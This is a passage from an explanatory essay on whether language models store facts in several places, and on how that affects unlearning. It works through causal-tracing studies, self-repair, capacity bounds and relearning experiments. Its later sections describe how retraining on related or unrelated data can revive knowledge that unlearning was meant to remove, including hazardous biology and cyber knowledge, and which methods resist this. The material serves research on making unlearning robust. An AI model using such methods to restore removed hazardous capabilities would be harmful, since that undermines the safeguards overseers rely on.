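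Now suppose two layers each write six units. As before, removing either one still leaves enough for the answer, but restoring either one in a damaged run would now bring the answer back.

Unlike removing one layer at a time, restoring one layer at a time can distinguish two complete copies of a fact from partial contributions that add up to more than the model needs. Meng and colleagues found weak effects for single MLP layers, which counts against the idea that several of these layers each hold a complete copy but doesn't rule out two copies that are each spread over several layers. A ten-layer window can't settle this either, because it might include both copies or just one.

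The example also shows that several sets of layers can each be sufficient without holding independent copies of the fact. With ten layers of one unit each, any six will produce the answer, which gives 210 sets. But any two of these sets share layers, since two separate sets would need twelve. Hochman and colleagues found that more than one set of layers often suffices, but this would point to independent copies only where the sets don't overlap.

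Real layers are also less interchangeable than those in the example. Meng and colleagues restored the subject's vector at different depths while holding its later MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. Evidently, the middle MLP layers have to process the early vector before other components can use it. This looks more like successive steps in one computation than spare copies.

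Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer retrieves some properties of the subject, that these outputs add up, and that attention then copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. To test this, they edited a single layer of GPT-2 XL to make the model give a new answer, which it did 99.8% of the time on a test of 10,000 facts.

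This shows that one layer can hold a new association strong enough to determine the answer, but not that training stored the old fact only in that layer. The new association could outweigh whatever the other layers still contribute.

Some correct answers don't seem to depend on a fact about the subject. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the word "Madame", a French title that is a good clue to a French place of death. If a model lost the stored fact but still answered correctly from such a clue, it might appear to have a second copy of it.

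#### Why blocking attention also needs windows

Geva and colleagues had a different reason for using windows of layers when they stopped the final token from attending to the subject. If they had blocked only one layer, the information might already have reached the final token through an earlier one, so they blocked nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Attention often reads the answer more than once. In GPT-2, the answer was the top token in the attention output at an average of 2.15 layers per query. But all of these layers can read the same vector at "Wagner", so the need for a window here is evidence that several layers read the answer, not that the fact is stored in more than one place.

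They also used windows to test where facts are stored, zeroing the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at the subject's last token. Their finding that early MLP layers supply most of the subject's attributes therefore applies to those layers together, and the test didn't measure how much any one of them would have supplied alone.

#### Associations outside the MLP layers

Attention heads are the clearest candidates for a second store in these experiments. The weights of some heads map a subject directly to an attribute. Geva and colleagues found such mappings in 150 heads of GPT-2, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads contained hundreds of them. A model might store the link between Honus Wagner and baseball in its early MLP layers and again in the weights of a later head.

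The researchers tested how much the heads depend on the earlier layers by giving later attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, from before most of the enrichment. This cut the rate at which attention extracted the answer by up to half. The remaining cases suggest that some heads can extract the answer without the full enrichment. These heads might use their own stored mapping, or they might need only the enrichment that had already happened.

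The heads also raise the rank of attributes that are not already prominent in the subject's vector. When the researchers projected that vector onto the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the attribute that attention extracted ranked only about 1,000th on average. The head raised it to first place. If the MLP layers add a weak "baseball" signal and the head's weights amplify it for this subject, then the MLP layers and the head each hold part of what the model needs rather than a full copy.

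Even before the first layer, the vectors for the subject's tokens encode some related words. Geva and colleagues projected these vectors onto the vocabulary and looked at the top 50 words for each subject's most informative token. On average, about 19% of those words were related to the subject in GPT-2 and about 29% in GPT-J. The share rises to nearly 50% in the enriched vector. An association can therefore begin in the token vectors, grow in the MLP layers and become strong enough to decide the answer in an attention head.

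Two studies described earlier also suggest that models produce a fact by adding up several contributions. In Google DeepMind's study, several MLP layers together produced the athletes' sports. Most of the mechanisms that Chughtai and colleagues found at the end of the prompt are too weak to produce an answer alone.

#### Differences between model families

Choe and colleagues ran similar tests in their comparison of model families, using 100 facts that each model could recall. In one experiment, they restored the subject's vector in a noisy run but forced the layers with the most concentrated effects to keep their noisy outputs. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed in four of the models:

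| Model | Attention forced to stay noisy | MLP forced to stay noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled onto Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

If other MLP layers held a complete spare copy of a fact, we would expect them to preserve more of the recovery. The large losses in the right-hand column therefore count against a spare copy of the average fact. They don't rule it out, because a noisy MLP output may add misleading information as well as remove the right information.

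The attention results are harder to explain. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the recovery from restoring attention came mostly from one early layer, yet keeping that layer noisy had little effect. Only zeroing five consecutive attention layers caused the large loss mentioned earlier.

Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take other routes when one attention layer is blocked. They interpret the overall result as evidence that Qwen-based models store many facts in early attention layers. But early attention also gathers the pieces of a name at its last token. If the model can't combine "Honus" with "Wagner", it may fail to identify the person, even if the fact is stored undamaged elsewhere. If several layers can each gather a name, the results would be the same even if none of those layers stored any facts.

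The pattern also varies within model families. LLaMA 3.2 3B depended on early attention, although most LLaMA models did not, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

Most of this evidence favours a single store built up over several layers, with enough surplus that the model can still give the answer after small losses. Attention heads may also store some of the same facts, but none of these experiments shows that a head can supply the answer when the MLP layers contribute nothing.

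### Facts needed at two depths

Learning the same fact twice may help a model that needs the fact at different stages of a computation. For example, to complete the prompt "The younger brother of Albert Wagner professionally plays the sport of" in two steps, the model must first identify Honus Wagner and then recall his sport.

When the prompt names Honus Wagner directly, the early MLP layers can recall his sport. If the model instead works out "Honus Wagner" in layer 15, those layers have already run at that position. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model needs another way to get from Honus Wagner to baseball, in layer 16 or later.

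*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained single facts and answers to two-step questions that combined those facts. When training continued long after the models had memorised these examples, they became able to answer two-step questions they hadn't seen.

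The models answered two-step questions correctly only when the underlying facts had also appeared in other two-step questions during training. If they had seen the facts only on their own, they could recall each one but failed to combine them.

The study's explanation is that the lower layers use the first fact to find the middle entity, such as Honus Wagner in the example, and the upper layers use the second fact to find the answer. A fact that the model also needs for second steps must therefore be available in the upper layers as well as the lower ones. If a fact appears only on its own, training doesn't reward the model for learning it in the upper layers, so it can stay in the lower ones.

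Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers helped the models combine facts that they had seen only separately. This fits the explanation, since shared weights make a fact learned in the lower layers available in the upper layers without a second copy.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, there is a clear reason to expect separate copies here. A fact used for both first and second steps must be available at two depths, so unless the layers share weights, it must be stored in two sets of parameters. But this conclusion is based on tracing the two steps and observing when the models fail. A more direct test would be to delete the fact from the lower layers and check whether the model could still use it for a second step.

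We can't assume that a large language model also has a second copy of Honus Wagner's sport. Ordinary text may rarely require the model to recall his sport as a hidden second step, and in that case training is unlikely to create another copy. A model can also avoid the problem by writing "Honus Wagner" before it answers. The name then enters the network again at the first layer, and the model can use the copy in its early layers.

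Some two-step questions also have shortcuts. A model may have learned the final answer directly from text about Albert Wagner, who also played baseball. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model identified Honus Wagner, let alone that it holds a late copy of his sport. A second copy is more plausible for widely discussed facts that are often a step towards something else.

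## How many places would an unlearning edit have to reach?

An edit that removes Honus Wagner's sport from a model has to break every path from his name to "baseball". The smallest set of components whose removal breaks them all is called a *cut*, and its size depends on how the components that store the fact connect to those that read it.

### Four ways to connect stores and readers

The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the possibilities raised so far. A real network could combine several of them.

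If five heads read "baseball" from a single store, destroying the store is enough, so the cut has a size of 1. An edit aimed at the readers would have to disable all five, because any head left working could still carry the answer. In general, the cut is 1 at the store and *n* at its *n* readers. A store counts as one even if it spans several layers. The main store for the athletes in Pythia 2.8B covers MLP layers 2 to 6, and an edit might have to change more than one of them.

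Now suppose that *k* stores can each supply "baseball" without the others. An edit then has to destroy all *k*, because any store it misses can still supply the answer. If three stores share one reader, disabling that reader would block the answer with a single change, but it would only suppress the fact, since another head might still read the three intact copies. The degenerate neurons that Chen and colleagues found would be an example of independent stores if each group stored the fact separately, but their tests didn't establish this.

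The third case is the earlier anti-erasure example, in which a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "baseball" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the net logit from 0.3 to 0, so the cut has size 1, however strongly the neuron appears to compensate.

Finally, many components may each make a small contribution. Suppose ten parts each add 0.3 to "baseball", for a total of 3.0, while "football" has a logit of 1.5. Removing five parts produces a tie, and removing six leaves "baseball" at 1.2, so the edit has to reach six places. With *n* parts of size *c* and a rival at *r*, it has to remove enough parts, *m*, that

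(*n* − *m*) × *c* < *r*

If the parts are unequal, the edit can remove the largest first. One part of 1.2 and nine of 0.2 also add up to 3.0, but removing the large part and two small ones lowers the total to 1.4, so three removals are enough.

This last kind of cut only changes which answer ranks first on a given prompt. After six of the ten equal parts are gone, "baseball" still has a logit of 1.2, and it would rank first again on a prompt where the next-highest answer had a logit of 1.0. To remove every trace of the fact, an edit would have to reach all ten parts.

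### Why a self-repair score can't count copies

Removing the head in the third case lowers the logit by 0.3 and the head's direct effect by 1.0, so self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7.

A true backup in place of the opponent would add nothing while the head works and 0.7 when the head is removed. Removing the head would then lower the logit from 1.0 to 0.7, and self-repair would again be −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. The two scores are identical, although removing the head leaves no support for the answer in the opponent case and 70% of the original support in the backup case.

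The table adds three more examples. In each row except the last, the rival answers have a logit of 0.

| Components | Logit before | Logit after one removal | Self-repair | Smallest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of +1.0 and an opponent of −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 head |
| Head of +1.0 and a backup that reads the same store | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 store |
| Head of +1.0 and a backup that reads a second store | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 stores |
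| Two stores, each with a head that always adds 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 stores |
| Ten parts of 0.3 and a rival at 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 6 parts |

Self-repair therefore doesn't imply a second copy, and a second copy can exist even when the self-repair score is zero. In the fourth row, the model holds two complete copies, but the score is zero because neither responds to the loss of the other.

The logit that remains after the removal would distinguish the opponent from the backup. It wouldn't show where the backup gets its information, because the second and third rows have the same logits before and after. Disabling both reader heads together wouldn't distinguish those rows either, because it would block the answer in both.

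The order in which researchers remove components can cause a related problem. McGrath and colleagues warn that an automated search that ranks components by their total effect will not fully reflect how the intact network works, though they say the ranking should still be somewhat informative because compensation is usually incomplete. But a search confined to the last token could at best find the components that read the fact, and would miss a single store that they all read from.

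The hydra experiment has this limitation because it disturbed only the last token. Its figure of about 70% is consistent with any of the first three rows, and with the fact being stored in either one place or five at "Wagner".

### A test that would count stores

To count the places that store a fact, researchers would need to ablate several candidates together at the subject's tokens and leave intact the components that read the fact. For "Honus Wagner", the candidates might be groups of MLP layers or early attention layers. Mean ablation over athletes from many sports would remove what is specific to Wagner but keep much of what marks him as an athlete. Researchers would then test whether the model still outputs the sport he played.

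With three candidates, the results would depend on how they share the work:

| Candidates ablated | Three complete stores | Three parts, any two of which are enough | Three necessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Answer survives | Answer survives | Answer lost |
| Any two | Answer survives | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| All three | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost |

Ablating two candidates at a time separates complete stores from overlapping parts, because it leaves a single candidate to supply the fact alone.

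A 32-layer model has 64 attention and MLP sublayers, which can form 43,744 combinations of up to three. Ablating every combination for each fact is possible in a small model, but grouping neighbouring layers would take much less compute. It would also help find stores that span several layers, which ablating individual sublayers could miss.

The test would need controls. If the model could no longer name Wagner's sport but still gave his birthplace correctly, the ablation probably hadn't just stopped it from identifying him. The experimenter should also test the model on an invented name, since "baseball" is a reasonable guess for an American athlete.

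Ablations at the subject's tokens would still miss some copies of the fact, including any in attention heads whose own weights link Wagner to baseball. A late MLP layer might also retrieve the fact at a later position, after attention has moved the subject's identity there. The test could show that no other copy remained only if its candidates included these components.

An unlearning edit may have to reach attention layers as well as MLP layers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers without MLP layers and found that, with enough training, they could hold about as much knowledge per parameter as ordinary ones. Attention layers can therefore store facts when a model has no MLP layers, but this doesn't show how storage is split in a model that has both.

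### How many copies could fit?

A model's capacity can set an upper limit on the number of copies, even without a direct count. Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. Because they generated these details at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must store to recall them as accurately as it did.

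GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models stored 2 to 2.3 bits of knowledge per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with *P* parameters can hold about 2*P* bits of knowledge. If it knows *N* facts of *b* bits each, one copy of everything takes *Nb* bits. If each copy takes as much space as a new fact, then *k* copies take *kNb* bits. This total can't exceed 2*P*, so

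*k* ≤ 2*P* / (*Nb*)

The details in one biography amount to about 47.6 bits, not counting the person's name. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters knows the details of 1 million people. The bound is then

*k* ≤ 200 million / 47.6 million ≈ 4.2

So the model has room for at most four copies of each biography. Including the names adds about 7 bits per person and lowers the bound to 3.6. With 4 million people, not counting names, the bound is about 1.05, so there is almost no room for second copies.

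#### When the bound is loose

The bound is only a weak limit on copies in a model that stores far less knowledge than it could. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. If such a model stored 100 million facts of 10 bits each, one copy of every fact would take up 1 billion bits, so the bound would allow 14 copies of each. Real models also need parameters for grammar and other abilities, which leaves less room for copies, but nobody knows how much less.

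The bound also limits only the average number of copies per fact. Storing Wagner's sport 100 times at 10 bits each would take 1,000 bits, a negligible part of 14 billion. The capacity limit therefore doesn't rule out extra copies of a particular fact, and the most widely discussed facts may well have more copies than average.

Even at full capacity, a model may have room for more than one copy of a fact. Two bits is the amount of distinct knowledge that training put into each parameter, but a parameter has room for more. Allen-Zhu and Li's models kept their knowledge when the researchers rounded each parameter to 8 bits, which could in principle hold four copies of 2 bits of knowledge. The formula gives a bound of one copy at full capacity only because it assumes that a second copy would displace other facts.

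Allen-Zhu and Li think that models near capacity store knowledge without much redundancy. When they removed the last layer from such models, the share of knowledge lost could be much larger than that layer's share of the parameters. They compare this to a combination lock, which needs all its parts to open. But they describe the experiment only briefly, without detailed results. Removing the last layer may also disrupt how the model produces answers, which would make much of the knowledge appear lost even if earlier layers held intact copies.

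Their results for *mixture-of-experts* models provide some further evidence. These models contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A version with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. If every expert had stored the same facts, capacity should have fallen far more. The experts must therefore have stored mostly different facts, at least when the models were near capacity.

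#### Later estimates of capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later measured capacity on a different task. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens and calculated how much the trained models could compress them. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the size of each parameter added very little. The researchers treat these results as lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights.

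*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, for models that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which reviews earlier work and then uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of closed models, puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

The closest recent test of factual knowledge is *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026). They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could perfectly learn each set of random facts, with sets ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, which agrees well with Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

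The table shows how the choice of estimate changes the bound for the model that knows 1 million biographies:

| Study | Bits per parameter | Most copies on average |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78–0.83 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | 2 | 4.2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04–2.19 | 4.3–4.6 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.51–3.83 | 7.4–8.0 |

The two studies that used facts are the most relevant, and they support a value of about 2. But all four studies used fairly small models and artificial data, so none directly measured the capacity of a large model trained on ordinary text.

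Basareh and colleagues also show why the formula has to count every parameter. Their models gave each person or thing its own token, and the embedding table, which holds one vector per token, grew with the number of facts. In the largest experiment, this table contained 99% of the parameters. The facts amounted to about 700,000 bits, and the rest of the network had 4,617 parameters. Storing the facts there would have required about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table.

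An edit to only the MLP layers of those models would have left that information unchanged. Ordinary language models split most names into tokens shared with other names, so one token's vector can rarely identify a person. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that the vectors for the subject's tokens may still hold part of a fact.

Related facts can take up less space than independent ones. Basareh and colleagues found that smaller models were enough when some facts followed from others, such as when every sibling relation appeared in both directions. In that case, *b* is smaller and the bound on copies is looser. A second copy might also take up less space than the first if the two could share some weights.

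### When the model can work the fact out again

A model may be able to reconstruct a fact even after an edit has destroyed every stored copy of it. If the edit removes the fact that Wagner played baseball but leaves the fact that he played for the Pittsburgh Pirates, the model can infer his sport from his team. The four examples above don't cover this case because it relies on other stored facts.

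Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, also treat unlearning as a search for a cut, but they remove facts instead of the components removed in the examples above. In one of their examples, a model unlearns that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but can still infer it from two facts it retains, that Ron is Arthur Weasley's child and that Ginny is too. These two facts form a supporting path, and unlearning either one breaks it.

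They assign each fact a confidence, based on how the model answers a multiple-choice question about it. A path is only as strong as its weakest fact:

confidence in path = lowest confidence in any fact on the path

The unlearning succeeds if the model's confidence in the target fact and in every known supporting path falls to a chosen threshold or below.

To find the paths, their method asks the model about related people and things, and also looks for names that appear in the model's intermediate layers but not in its answers. A language model then checks whether each path supports the target. Finally, the method chooses a set of facts to forget that breaks every path while keeping the model's total confidence in those facts as low as possible.

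For Wagner, there might be two supporting paths, with these invented confidences:

| Path | Fact about Wagner | General fact |
|---|---|---|
| Team | He played for the Pirates (0.90) | The Pirates are a baseball team (0.99) |
| Position | He was a shortstop (0.60) | Shortstop is a baseball position (0.99) |

The minimum cut removes the two facts about Wagner, which have a total weight of 1.50. It keeps the general facts, which the model uses to answer many other questions. Including the target, the edit would have to remove three facts.

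Wang, Niu and colleagues tested the method on facts about Harry Potter characters in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They report that removing selected supporting facts made the targets much harder to reconstruct than removing the targets alone, while preserving the models' other abilities. However, the method cuts only the paths its search finds, and they acknowledge that one search can miss some.

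Components also differ in how much other knowledge would be lost by deleting them. A whole MLP layer counts as one place in a cut, but deleting it would destroy far more than the fact about Wagner's sport. The smallest cut may therefore be a poor choice for an edit if a cut with more components does less damage to other facts.

The number of places an edit would have to reach is the number of facts multiplied by the number of stores for each fact. If each of the three facts about Wagner had two stores, an edit would have to reach six places. If a model still answers "baseball" after an edit, it may have another copy of the fact, or it may have inferred the answer from Wagner's connection to the Pirates.

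### How imperfect edits add up

Every extra store is another chance for an edit to fail. Suppose an editing method destroys any given store 90% of the time, and successes at different stores are independent. The chance of destroying all *k* stores is then 0.9*ᵏ*:

| Stores | Chance of destroying all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 6 | 53% |

If each fact is stored in three places and an unlearning method succeeds at each place 90% of the time, independently, about 270 of 1,000 targeted facts would keep at least one working copy. To remove all three copies of a fact 95% of the time, the method would need a 98.3% success rate at each place.

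Real failures are probably not independent. The chance of complete success ranges from 70%, if failures never coincide, to 90%, if an edit that fails at one store always fails at the other two. The 73% figure is therefore close to the worst case for three stores.

An edit has more room for error when a fact depends on many partial contributions. In the example with ten parts of 0.3, an edit that tried to remove all ten would need to remove only six for "football" to win. If each removal independently had a 90% chance of success, at least six would succeed 99.8% of the time. If the edit targeted exactly six parts, it would have to remove all of them, and the chance would fall to 53%.

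## Do standard unlearning methods reach the backup paths?

Most unlearning methods train the model to stop giving the answer, without first locating the components that store the fact. *Gradient ascent*, one of the simplest methods, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the text it should forget. Each weight changes according to how much it currently affects that prediction, so training may leave a backup unchanged if it has no effect until another component fails.

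### How gradient training treats a backup

Suppose the logit of "baseball" on the Honus Wagner prompt is

*L* = *a* + 0.7*b*(1 − *a*) − *c*

where *a* is the strength of the primary path, *b* the strength of a backup and *c* the strength of a suppressor that writes against the answer. Before unlearning, *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, so *L* is 1. The backup adds nothing at this point because 1 − *a* is zero.

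Each training step changes the three numbers in proportion to their gradients, which measure how fast *L* changes with each of them. The primary path's gradient is 1 − 0.7*b*, or 0.3, since the backup would make up for 70% of any loss. The backup's is 0.7(1 − *a*), or 0. The suppressor's has a size of 1, because nothing in the example compensates for it. With steps of size 0.1, training goes as follows:

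| Steps | Primary path, *a* | Backup, *b* | Suppressor, *c* | Written by both paths | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

After nine steps, the logit is about zero, but the two paths still write a combined 0.90. The backup received no training signal at first and only a weak one later, as the primary path lost strength. Suppression was the faster solution, because without a suppressor the logit would still have been 0.90 after nine steps, and training would have needed 29 steps to bring both paths to zero.

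Unlearning can lead a model to suppress a fact even if the model has no backup path. With only the primary path, the logit is *L* = *a* − *c*, and its gradients with respect to *a* and *c* both have size 1. After five steps the logit is zero, but the primary path still writes 0.5. So a fact's survival after unlearning is not, by itself, evidence of a second store.

This simplified illustration reduces each path to one number. It assumes that all three numbers are equally easy to change, that the backup contributes nothing at first, and that training stops when the logit reaches zero. In GPT-2 small, the known backups contribute a little in the intact model, so they would receive some training signal from the start. Many methods also train on text that the model should remember, which would penalize a suppressor that damages other answers.

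However, training could plausibly find a suppressor. Intact models already contain components that write against an answer, such as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, and training could strengthen them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found a simple form of suppression in a small artificial network. A feature that no longer showed in the output could survive behind an activation threshold, and restoring a single bias value partly exposed it. The study doesn't claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

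*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) found a similar order in language models. The study moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their unlearned ones and tested the model along the way. The model first stopped reproducing the wording of the forgotten text but still did fairly well on the underlying knowledge, and it lost more of that knowledge further along the line. Training need not follow a straight line, so this doesn't show the order in which the model lost these abilities during unlearning.

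### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

In the example with a backup, removing the suppressor would raise the logit from 0 to 0.90 without teaching the model anything. If many forgotten facts shared that suppressor, retraining the model on some of them could weaken the suppressor and bring back the others.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for this kind of recovery. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. They chose independent facts. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man appeared in 1980. So if the retrained model could answer the remaining questions, it must have kept the information.

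Because the facts are independent of one another, the model is also unlikely to have inferred the answers from related facts. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of inference in their Harry Potter experiments.

Three of the datasets contained knowledge from the model's original training: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on them:

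- *Gradient difference* combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on text to keep.
- *RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, disturbs the model's activations in some layers when it reads the forgotten material.
- *Random incorrect answer* trains the model on wrong answers.

They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

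Both accuracies refer to the facts left out of retraining. The rate was above 88% for every method on all three datasets when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining still brought back many of the forgotten years.

These results can be explained without a second copy of each fact. If unlearning had destroyed one copy and left another working, the model would have answered correctly before retraining. So any spare copy must have been blocked or too weak to determine the answer, and retraining on other facts must have removed that obstacle. But an obstacle shared by many facts would produce the same recovery even if the model stored each fact only once.

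Rather than adding a suppressor, unlearning may have created the shared obstacle by damaging the heads that read many facts, and retraining may have repaired them. One intact store per fact would be enough to explain the recovery in that case too.

Deeb and Roger confirmed that their test can detect suppression. They taught the model facts by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned those facts by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts didn't change. Accuracy on the facts fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining raised it back to 83%.

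#### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The fourth dataset contained birth years for invented people, which the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. In an early version of the study, they reported that retraining recovered these too. A reviewer's question led them to find that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. After they fixed this, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer, but stayed high for RMU.

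A recovery rate below 35% means the model answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and a model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. So two of the methods seem to have removed most of the birthday information, although they failed to remove facts from the original training.

Extra copies could explain the difference if the original training stored facts in more places than fine-tuning did. But Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which could be true even if the number of copies were the same. The birthdays were also random and all took the same form, so we can't be sure that fine-tuning made them easier to remove.

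The RMU results are more informative because all three methods started from a model with the same birthdays in its weights. If that model held spare copies of the birthdays, the gradient difference and random incorrect answer methods must have reached most of them. Either RMU missed copies that the other two methods reached or, more simply, it disturbed the activations and left the stored birthdays in place.

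### What kind of retraining revives a fact?

If unlearning leaves a shared obstacle, retraining should recover the forgotten facts best when it uses text that activates that obstacle, even if the text is unrelated to those facts. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found evidence for this using TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers on 200 invented authors.

Researchers made a Llama 2 model forget ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then retrained one group of models on other questions about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces, and another group on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

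Retraining on name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names much more effectively than retraining on other questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions brought the names back within a few updates, while the other questions brought back none, however long retraining continued.

The name questions contained no information about the missing authors, so the names must have remained somewhere in the weights. The result also suggests that the block created by unlearning depended on the type of question. The block could still have been hiding a copy of each name that unlearning missed, but the result can be explained without one.

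Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that text on a related topic is best at reviving forgotten material. When they trained on each type of text for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery, most of that advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text was about as effective as passages about Harry Potter. Filler is unlikely to restore facts that have been erased, so unlearning had probably made a shallow change that almost any further training could disturb.

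Paraphrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning made the forgotten names harder to revive. In terms of the gradient example, a suppressor that responds to only one form of question can't block the answer to every paraphrase. Training is therefore more likely to change something the paraphrases share, which could be the store itself. Yoon and colleagues didn't locate the weights that changed, so this explanation is untested.

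#### Readers that don't need to know the fact

*TULIP* (2026) helps explain why retraining on unrelated facts might repair a damaged reader. The researchers took hidden states from a model that knew a fact and inserted them into one that had never learned it. Beyond a certain layer, which varied by input, the second model could turn those states into the answer as well as the first could.

The later layers therefore perform a general function that doesn't depend on having learned the particular fact. If unlearning damages those layers, training on other facts can rebuild them. Even reaching every backup reader would not help much, because retraining could restore one of them, and it could then read the fact from the remaining store.

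### Dominant and minor components

Forgotten facts may also return together because unlearning mostly changes features that many facts share. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for such features in the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A few *dominant* components accounted for most of the variation between activations on the forgotten text, and many *minor* components for the rest.

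Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along the dominant components. Retraining then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while it reversed changes along minor components much less. Xiao and colleagues derived a formula for this from a simplified, linear model of training:

recovery along component *k* ≈ 1 − exp(−*cσₖ*²*T*)

Here *σₖ*² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a positive constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one component, the formula predicts that it will reverse only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

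The researchers therefore designed a method that removes the dominant components before computing the unlearning objective, so that training has to change the minor ones. They tested it with an existing method called MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions. They also combined it with CIR, a technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions, first after unlearning and then after retraining on other forgotten facts:

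| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With minor components targeted | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Targeting minor components made little difference by itself. CIR did much more, and the combination left accuracy not far above what guessing would give.

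These results fit suppression better than missed copies. A change along directions that many facts share probably blocks those facts together, and retraining on any of them could remove the block. If the edit had instead left a second store untouched, it would be harder to explain why retraining specifically restores the dominant components.

But we can't conclude that the combined method erases facts. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss information if unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the model. Xiao and colleagues describe minor components as carrying information specific to individual samples, so their method may hide facts in this way. Retraining on other facts would then fail to recover a hidden fact, even though the model still stores it.

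Components are also directions in the activations, and many parts of a network can write to the same direction, so the analysis doesn't show whether the information along a given component came from one layer or several.

### Retraining on the facts themselves

Several other recent tests retrained models on the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that this quickly restored the knowledge after gradient ascent and two other common methods. Models treated with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model trained from the start without the facts. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single pass through the forgotten data also weakened the unlearning achieved by two newer methods.

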